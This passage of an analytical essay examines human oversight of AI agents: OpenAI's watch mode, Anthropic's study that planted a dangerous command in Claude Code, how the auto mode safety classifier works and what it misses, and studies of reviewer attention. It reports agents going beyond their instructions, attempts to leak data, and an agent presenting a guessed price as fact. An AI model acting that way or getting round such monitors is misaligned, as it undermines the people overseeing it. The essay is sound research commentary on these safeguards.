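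Atlas, a complete web browser, followed in October 2025. Its agent could work on sites where the user was already signed in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent paused on specific sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack and advised users to monitor the agent.

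When Atlas came out, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, objected that its main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. He wanted a detailed explanation of what Atlas itself did to prevent these attacks.

Watch mode detects when the user has left the page, but not when she has it open and is looking at her phone or staring at the screen without reading. A car's torque sensor has the same weakness, since a nudge of the steering wheel registers as attention. Even a user who reads everything may miss an attack, because attackers can hide instructions in a page's invisible elements or metadata, as OpenAI acknowledged in July. She can see only what the agent does next, and by then it may have sent her data to the attacker.

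Serious errors are also rare enough to make watching difficult. Operator made five serious errors in 100 tasks before OpenAI added safeguards. If confirmations prevented 90 percent of those, one would remain in every 200 tasks, and a user would have to watch all 200 to have a chance of catching it. Mackworth's subjects had a signal every few minutes and still missed some. As agents improve, errors become rarer and watching for them becomes harder.

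OpenAI had answered this kind of objection before Willison's post. In the Operator card, it described its safeguards as complementary layers, each reducing the remaining risk, and called watch mode, confirmations and refusals "speed bumps for potential attackers". Some of Atlas's safeguards worked whether or not anyone was watching. Its agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and users could run it without access to their signed-in accounts. Willison's description is therefore too harsh if it means that OpenAI had little else, though the launch post gave no test results that would let outsiders judge how well the other safeguards worked.

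Safeguards work best together when they fail at different times. Watch mode and confirmations both depend on the user, who is likely to fail at both when she is tired, so watch mode adds less protection than its place on a list of safeguards suggests. It still prevents the agent from spending an hour in her email account while she is out of the house, which is useful even if she watches badly.

Watch mode requires the user to supervise the agent for as long as it works, which takes much more of her time than a confirmation lasting a few seconds. Futurism had already complained about Operator's confirmations, arguing that an agent whose work needs checking isn't really acting on the user's behalf. If Operator needs ten minutes to tidy an inbox that the user could tidy in eight, she loses two minutes and saves only the manual effort. Limiting watch mode to sensitive sites reduces the time spent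 watching, but it still affects email management, one of the uses OpenAI expected.

### Agents that work while the user is away

OpenAI has since closed all three products that had watch mode. ChatGPT agent is no longer available. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* still described the pause on financial sites. But OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August, and *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas has shut down.

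Two browsers now do the work of OpenAI's earlier browser agents. One is built into the ChatGPT desktop app, and the user can follow the agent on the same page. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the agent asks before using a new website unless the user has changed that setting. The other, the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a task can continue after users close their computer or turn off their phone, and that it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Neither help page mentions watch mode. OpenAI may have kept an undocumented version for some sites, but if cloud browser tasks can continue while the user's phone is off, they cannot generally require someone to watch.

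At first watch mode was less necessary for the cloud browser, because OpenAI told users in July 2026 to keep tasks to public websites that required no sign-in or payment. By November the browser could sign in to a utility account, or reconcile invoices and update the records in a company's accounting software. Operator and Atlas had required users to watch when the agent had this kind of access.

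OpenAI now asks users to supervise mainly at a few moments. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new site in the cloud browser. When a site requires a password, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user types the password into a form that the agent cannot read. The user must also confirm bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. Users can let the agent visit every site without asking, though OpenAI advises against it. Even then, they must still confirm important actions.

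OpenAI's Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, go further because they often start work without a request. A dot is a personal agent with its own computer in the cloud. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) recounts from OpenAI's announcement that a dot can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps. While its user is busy elsewhere, it looks through her connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example, in which a dot finds that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300 and starts a refund request once she agrees.

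Watch mode treated the user's absence as a failure, but a dot's user is normally absent and supervises it mostly through rules she sets beforehand and approvals she gives afterwards. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what their dots may do on their own, and it lists a separate check before dots act. In ChatGPT, a user with an eligible personal account can also choose "Always allow" for connected apps and receive no further prompts for supported actions, although OpenAI doesn't offer this choice for actions that need additional safety review.

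Purchases have stricter supervision. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot buy things with the user's payment card. The user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). In December OpenAI extended Wallet to American subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan, and dots became able to sign in to websites with saved passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

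A fingerprint is a better presence check than an open tab because it shows that a particular person is there at the moment of the decision, and it takes her only about a second. But she can give it without reading the total, much as the Port Hedland driver pressed reset. She also sees less than Operator's user, who could watch the agent shop and might notice it follow a strange link or pass over a cheaper seller. When she approves the result, she has to rely on what the dot shows her. This approval may not remain part of every purchase, since Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

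## Planted threats in airport screening and planted commands in Claude Code

A fingerprint shows that the user was there when she approved a purchase, and watch mode showed that she had the page open, but neither shows whether she would have stopped a bad action. The most direct way to find out is to show her one and see what she does. Airports have tested their X-ray screeners this way for more than twenty years. In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar test on people using its coding agent, Claude Code.

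### Fictional weapons in real bags

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. For example, it may place a gun from its image library at a random spot in the X-ray of a passenger's suitcase. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, a message tells her that the gun was a test, and she examines the suitcase again without it. If she presses the button when the software has planted nothing, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If she misses a planted image, a message eventually tells her so, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

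Airports usually plant threat images in 1 to 4 percent of bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport that planted them in 2.9 percent. Each of its two image libraries held about a thousand images, showing roughly 250 objects, mostly bombs, from four angles. The software logs every hit and miss. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

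In the United States, managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must check screeners' scores every month and send anyone below a secret target to remedial training. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, TSA also uses the planted images to keep screeners attentive and to show them items they rarely see. But the agency's records for 2009 to 2014 were incomplete because software was incompatible and scores could not be uploaded automatically. TSA had not analysed the scores it did have for national trends.

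A screener's score is fair only if it reflects her ability rather than the luck of which images she got. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of these scores using 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula, r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁), where r₁ is the reliability of a test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long.

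In the first six months, 93 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. Doubling the number of images would raise it to 2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7), or 0.82, just above the 0.8 that testing experts recommend when a score has consequences for the person. By the same formula, a single image has a reliability of about 0.02. By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach 0.7, because most screeners were catching nearly everything and their scores barely differed. They may have improved at the job or learned to recognise the pictures.

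Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners stopped 79 percent of these items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. The scores therefore give some indication of who will catch a real bomb. However, screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items. Some planted images look artificial, which makes them too easy to spot.

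### Why rare threats get past people

TIP is also meant to make screeners better at their job, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched artificial luggage for targets. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the bags did.

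Wolfe and other colleagues later found the effect in professional screeners at the TSA as well. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for it in radiologists. Over nine months, they planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in this review, where half the cases had cancer.

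The rarity of each kind of threat also matters, because people who are good at spotting common threats can still miss rare ones. Players of a phone game about baggage screening found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

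Some of these misses happen because the person responds too quickly. Someone who has pressed "no target" fifty times in a row may press it again before she has finished looking, and in easy searches the effect can disappear if she can correct her answer. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that correction doesn't help in harder searches. An "are you sure?" box after an approval prompt might likewise help a developer who clicked out of habit, but it would do little for one who read the command and thought it was fine.

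*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed to remove the effect: making people wait before they answer, showing them the image in two halves, filming them, and using an eye tracker to tell them which parts they had not yet looked at. Rest breaks may not solve the problem either. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners checked simulated cabin baggage for an hour, some with ten-minute breaks and some without. Performance did not fall in either group. The breaks only reduced the screeners' distress, while changing the number of threats changed how readily they raised an alarm.

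### Better detection or just more alarms

If people miss threats because threats are rare, planting some should help them catch more. But a screener who catches more threats may only have become more willing to flag a bag, in which case she will also stop more bags that contain only harmless items, such as hairdryers.

Signal detection theory measures a screener's sensitivity and criterion separately. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of threats she catches, F is the share of harmless bags she stops, and z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. The criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a higher value means she is more reluctant to raise an alarm. A screener who catches 70 percent of threats and stops 5 percent of harmless bags has a d′ of 2.17. If she relaxes her criterion until she catches 90 percent of threats, with no change in sensitivity, she will stop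 about 19 percent of harmless bags.

There is fairly clear evidence that when targets are rare, people's criterion changes much more than their sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while the average change in sensitivity was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The 1.8 figure is probably too high because small studies found the largest shifts in criterion, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified. Still, it would take a lot of missing data to reverse such a large difference between the two changes.

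Results from experiments with planted items are less consistent. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 simulated bags, 2 percent of which contained a weapon. The researchers interrupted the search ten times with a burst of 40 bags, half of which contained a weapon, and told people whether they were right only during these bursts. People caught the rare weapons as often as the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without) stayed about the same. Two later studies, of professional baggage screeners and of specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that such bursts also improved sensitivity.

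Chen and Howe hoped to use planted items to replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in the Australian state of Victoria. In their laboratory test, one observer looked at each image instead of two, and the observers used the time saved to look at extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4 percent to 44 percent. The observers knew that images had been planted and why. In the first of two experiments, they took much longer to decide that an image was clear, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. The new system caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They compared the system with double reading, though, so they didn't test whether planted items help a person who works alone.

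Becker and colleagues did test that, by having students search for a letter T among Ls. Of 250 ordinary displays, 10 percent contained a T. Students found a larger share of these Ts when the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all had a T, each followed by a message that circled it. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. That looks like better sensitivity, but a rise in false alarms is hard to detect when they are so rare, and the researchers could not calculate d′.

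In their other experiments, students who had to look for both Ts and Os got no better at finding Os when only Ts were planted. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most. The message after each planted item helped but was not essential. When about half the students never got it, they improved, as did those who got it. The improvement seemed to come from targets feeling more common.

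This suggests that a developer who has learned to expect planted deletions from an AI agent may still approve commands that upload her passwords to a stranger. Airports have the same problem because weapons come in many shapes. A varied library may be enough if people learn to look for a category such as "weapons" or "irreversible commands", but Becker and colleagues leave that question open. They cite field research in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with airports that had not. American performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much detection improved there or whether needless searches also increased.

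A shift in criterion can still be useful, because a user who approves nearly everything is too reluctant to object, and refusing a harmless command usually leads to nothing worse than another attempt by the agent. Caruso and colleagues' results also favour TIP's way of giving feedback. People became most reluctant to report a target when they received feedback on every decision, which kept reminding them that nothing was there. TIP gives feedback on planted images and on alarms, but not on the thousands of bags that a screener rightly clears.

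### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code edits files and runs commands in a developer's project, and by default it used to ask for approval before doing either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company changed this default. Its main evidence is an experiment with a planted item.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

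Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. A classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
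|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the person as a second line of defence would have added little. The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it let through.

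Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline was much steeper than the one in Mackworth's watch. Part of it may reflect which testers got that far, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read. The low early rate is more troubling, because even the freshest testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

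According to Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules, such as those allowing anything that runs in Python, were so broad that they effectively allowed everything.

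The 97 percent approval rate is the weakest part of this evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports that the classifier approves more than 99 percent of harmless actions. A careful user with a well-behaved agent and a careless user could have the same approval rate, which is the reason for planting commands.

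Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presents for approval. Some will have wanted a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch problems, but they probably read enough of the plan to dislike it. Users also know what they want, which helps them judge a plan more than it helps them judge the sixtieth request to run a shell command.

### How far the 13.6 percent can be trusted

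With 1,053 people, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points in either direction. The bigger uncertainty is how closely these sessions resemble real work.

The testers were working in a practice environment, not on their own code, so they had less reason to stop a harmful command than a developer whose customers' records would be deleted. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Both would make the figure too low. Knowing about the evaluation could have made testers more careful and raised the figure, but this effect was probably smaller.

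It is also unclear how skilled they were. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption that Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them developers. A tester who can't read shell commands will fail however attentive she is, so a rest or a reminder won't help her.

Rarity explains only some of the misses. Wolfe's participants still caught 70 percent of targets when one bag in a hundred had one. They knew what they were looking for, and airport screeners know that TIP is testing them, whereas Anthropic's testers were doing a coding task and had no warning. The study therefore measures what people catch by default, which is the right measure for most users of Claude Code, but not what they could catch if they expected a planted command. Each tester was also given only one planted command, so the results can't distinguish people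 who never look from people who look half the time.

Anthropic chose the test, wrote the classifier's rules and profits if customers leave its agent running for hours. It doesn't say how many different commands the study used or how it picked them, and a set of blatant ones would make a classifier built to recognise them look better than it is. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is wide enough that a good deal of bias wouldn't close it. If real developers caught four times as many of the planted commands as these testers did, they would catch 54 percent.

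Anthropic compared its classifier with human reviewers who were prompted to approve one command after another, the arrangement most likely to produce approval fatigue. It reports no comparison with better human review, such as reviewers who saw fewer prompts, or who learned of their mistake and then faced a second planted command.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some of the agent's actions to the classifier. Claude can read and search files without a classifier check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later, and run commands allowed by the user's narrow rules, though auto mode suspends the broad ones. All other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its quick first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this pass wrongly flagged 8.5 percent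 of harmless actions. The classifier then reasons through the flagged actions, which cut wrong blocks to 0.4 percent.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. A human reviewer lacks this protection against persuasive explanations. The classifier also doesn't read command output or web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate scanner checks those and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

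In auto mode, the developer who asked for her shop to be moved to a new database would probably never see the harmless prompts of the first hour. The command to delete the old customer table would go to the classifier, which could block it because it is irreversible and she never mentioned the table. The classifier can't see the copying job's output, so an unfinished copy could not be its reason for blocking the command. If it took "move the shop" as permission to delete the old table, the command would run.

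In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed varied between tests.

| Dangerous actions | Missed by the classifier |
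|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions (earlier version) | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (earlier version) | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |

The 17 percent figure, which Anthropic called "the honest number", is based on very few cases, but they are the only ones here that arose in real work.

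When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals, or stops if it is running without a user interface. A few actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, are not allowed in auto mode, so a user who wants one must change mode or run the command herself.

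The fallback returns decisions to a user who may have spent hours on something else, which is the problem Bainbridge found in control rooms. The user does have the advantage of not having spent those hours clicking "approve". Nobody has reported how well people judge prompts that come after such a gap.

### Replacing the reviewer or helping her

Much of the case for auto mode depends on what users were already doing. For the quarter of sessions that began with prompts off, the only alternative to the classifier was no check. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 percent. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses auto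 mode, and another AI model did the grading. An advantage of this data is that the users were working on their own projects.

The prompt injection tests are weak evidence that auto mode prevents hijacking, because the models resisted almost every attempt without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With no permission checks at all, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded.

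Willison, who had criticized Atlas for relying on a watchful user, accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts. But he points to the 11 percent it misses and asks for more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version could stop an agent from installing a harmful package that a project's instructions present as routine. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do damage, a safeguard that depends on neither the user nor the classifier.

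The main weakness of the classifier, and the starting point for the case for repairing human review, is that it has to infer what the user agreed to, whereas the user knows. Anthropic already had the means to run something like TIP by planting a command, telling the user about it after she clicked, and planting another later. The airport and laboratory research suggests that users would catch more harmful commands, mostly of the kinds they had seen planted, but would probably refuse more harmless ones too. Airports can also send poor screeners for retraining, but Anthropic can't require this of its customers, and many of them would turn the tests off as they turned off the prompts.

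Planting test items would have to improve human review enormously to compete on routine commands. A developer who catches 13.6 percent would still miss more than half if she caught three times as many. It makes more sense to save her attention for plans and for the few commands where her intention is in doubt, and to plant test items there.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would use auto mode by default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although the published figures come only from Claude Code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A user who does this by switching all the prompts back on will be in the same position as the testers, who after fifty prompts caught one dangerous command in twenty.

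## Inferring attention from how people review agents' work

A planted command tests attention directly, but it interrupts the user, and a single result is weak evidence about any one person. Computers already record behavior that might indicate attention without interrupting her, such as how long she spends on a review, what she types and how much she comments. A camera can also track her gaze, as some cars already do, and a watch can measure her heart rate.

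*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these signals together in 36 participants aged 19 to 35, most of whom described their Python skills as intermediate. Each did six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function and the participant decided when it was ready to hand off. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it contained a visible error, which made an automatic test fail and was explained in a comment. In the last two the error was silent, meaning the code passed the test but did not meet the requirements.

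The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured their heart activity and breathing, while software logged their typing and cursor movements.

In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a member's charges. The function was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds too. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal the error.

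Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from nine of 12 on the billing task to one of 12 on a task about merging class times. Beginners fixed 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but these groups had only six and seven people. Some participants probably missed errors they would not have recognised however hard they looked, and measuring their attention cannot reveal this.

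In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory test. In 23 of these, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. Software that only counted checks would have rated nearly all 71 reviews as active.

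After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the second round, participants fixed 51 percent of the silent errors, up from 28 percent in the first. They did extra checks about as often as before (in 91 percent of cases, compared with 92), but the checks were better targeted. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, had begun to suspect "a trap". Practice may also explain part of the improvement.

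### What distinguished a catch from a miss

| Measure, for silent errors | Fixed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence out of 5, first and second round | 4.30 and 4.22 | 4.12 and 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62 percent | 43 percent |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Heart and breathing measures | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

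Participants' confidence was almost useless as a signal. They rated it at 4 or 5 after 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), so an agent that asked users whether they were sure before each handoff would mostly be told yes. Participants stayed about as confident in the second round, after seeing how their earlier solutions did.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people caught one silent error and missed the other, and ten of them rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. People who usually rated themselves a 5 were not reliably more careful than people who usually rated themselves a 3. Participants also gave these ratings after the task, so finding an error may have made them feel more thorough.

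Time on the task looks like the best signal in the table, but people who catch an error take longer partly because they then have to fix it and test the new version. The right amount of time also depends on the task. The billing task had the most catches and the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-time task, and only one of 12 found the error. A single time threshold for both tasks would mainly measure which task the user had.

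The typing data pose a worse problem for designers, because people who caught the error spent longer without typing. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing for a catch and 2.5 minutes for a miss. Gaps between keystrokes also tended to be longer when people caught the error, while typing speed and cursor distance made no difference. The researchers suggest that people who had stopped typing may have been reading the code or working out what could go wrong. An inactivity timer, the kind of signal that OpenAI's watch mode relied on, would therefore flag the careful readers. The developer moving her shop to a new database would be most likely to trigger it at prompt 47 if she stopped to think about the command.

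Reversing the rule, so that the agent trusts a user who goes quiet, would not work either. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses in a laboratory and had little opportunity to wander off, whereas a developer at home might go quiet because she is making lunch. Even in the laboratory, participants probably spent some of the quiet time waiting for the agent to reply.

The number of fixations per minute, or times the eye rests on one point, was not consistently related to catching the error. Across all participants, people had fewer fixations per minute in tasks where they caught the error. But the 16 people who caught the error in one task and missed it in another had about seven more per minute when they caught it. The overall difference may have reflected which people tended to catch errors, so a system that learned it from one group of users could misjudge another. Software can still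 use gaze to tell whether someone is facing the screen.

The heart and breathing measures did not differ between catches and misses, or even between correct code and code with a visible error. They changed mainly over the session, as participants settled in. The researchers averaged them over whole tasks, which could have hidden a brief change at the moment someone noticed a problem. The glasses also had a pulse sensor, but its signal was too noisy to use.

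Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, measured attention over seconds instead of minutes. They gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time and deliberately made some suggestions wrong. For example, a student who needed a counter to go up might see a line that made it go down. Students who spent longer on suggestions tended to accept fewer of the wrong ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.26, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A short look can mean that a programmer is careless, or experienced enough to spot a bad line at once.

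How often students pressed Tab to accept suggestions correlated much more strongly with accepting wrong ones (0.73). This is weaker evidence than it seems because both measures count acceptances, so a student who accepts everything will accept the wrong suggestions too. The acceptance rate is also uninformative when an agent rarely makes mistakes, as with Claude Code's permission prompts.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

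The agent's recent record might help predict when its user's attention will lapse. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Perhaps a failure makes people suspicious, and a single success is enough to reassure them.

These groups are very small. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six others, who may have been weaker reviewers. Three more catches would have brought the smaller group to 36 percent, close to the average for the whole study. The researchers checked that the difference was not just due to which tasks each group had, and they still call the result suggestive. Overall, participants caught about as many silent errors after a visible failure as before one. If the effect is real, a user is more alert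 when the agent has just recovered from an obvious mistake than when it has been working smoothly, regardless of what her eyes and hands are doing.

### Rising approvals on GitHub

A laboratory session is too short to show how reviewers change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses public records from GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. It covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

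The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less so. From the first tenth of reviewers' experience to the last, comments on specific lines of code fell 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell 28 percent.

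The researchers think reviewers most likely became habituated, inspecting less after many good experiences, but reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, to trust good work. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests also did not get smaller. Approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, whereas steadily improving agents should have produced a trend by date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and with a median of 17 reviews per reviewer, the two effects are hard to separate.

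The main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. The same pattern would appear if the code had improved, or if reviewers had learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Counting the defects found after approval would be a much better test.

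The same records show that a time measure can mislead. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Software that treated this delay as reading time would rate reviewers as more than three times as careful as before, but requests probably spent much of the delay waiting in a queue.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for an early warning in the wording of 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. They found none in four common measures of how varied, technical and constructive a comment is. Comments averaged 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the ones they wrote were as good as before by these measures. Shifts in approval also helped to predict later changes in how technical the comments were, with little sign of the reverse, so any warning from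 wording would come late.

The researchers had slightly more success with a model that compared a reviewer's recent comments with her earliest ones. It classified groups of comments as coming from the first or second half of her history with a little over 60 percent accuracy when both halves count equally, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They consider this kind of comparison usable for monitoring, but that seems too optimistic, because they trained the model to detect the passage of time, and a reviewer's comments also change when she moves to another part of the project.

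### A clearer display that made people surer of their mistakes

Reviewers might pay better attention if agents gave them something easier to review. Many agents show a trace, a record of their plan and actions, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested traces from Microsoft's browser agent Magentic-UI.

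Participants using the existing trace found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

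The second study compared three summaries of finished work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants correctly judged 39 percent of the wrong answers. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they correctly judged 65 percent, although the tasks were different and the checklist took them longer. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. People can easily recognise a sensible plan, but they can't tell from the plan whether the agent made a mistake in carrying it out, such as reading the wrong price off a page.

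For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to highlighted passages in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Correctly identifying a wrong answer took them 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. Their accuracy rose only from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, or two more correct judgements out of 48.

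Participants caught no more errors with the new display. The detailed results imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from right answers they had rejected with the old one. Their average confidence in the 11 mistaken acceptances rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green check marks in the new display may have contributed to this rise. The researchers had written the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark.

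With only 12 people, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. But the effects illustrate another difficulty with using passive signals, because the meaning of the signals changes with the display. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays, yet an agent that learned normal reading times from the old trace would take the quicker reviews as a sign of carelessness, and one that relied on confidence would report that supervision had improved.

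### How developers say they ration their attention

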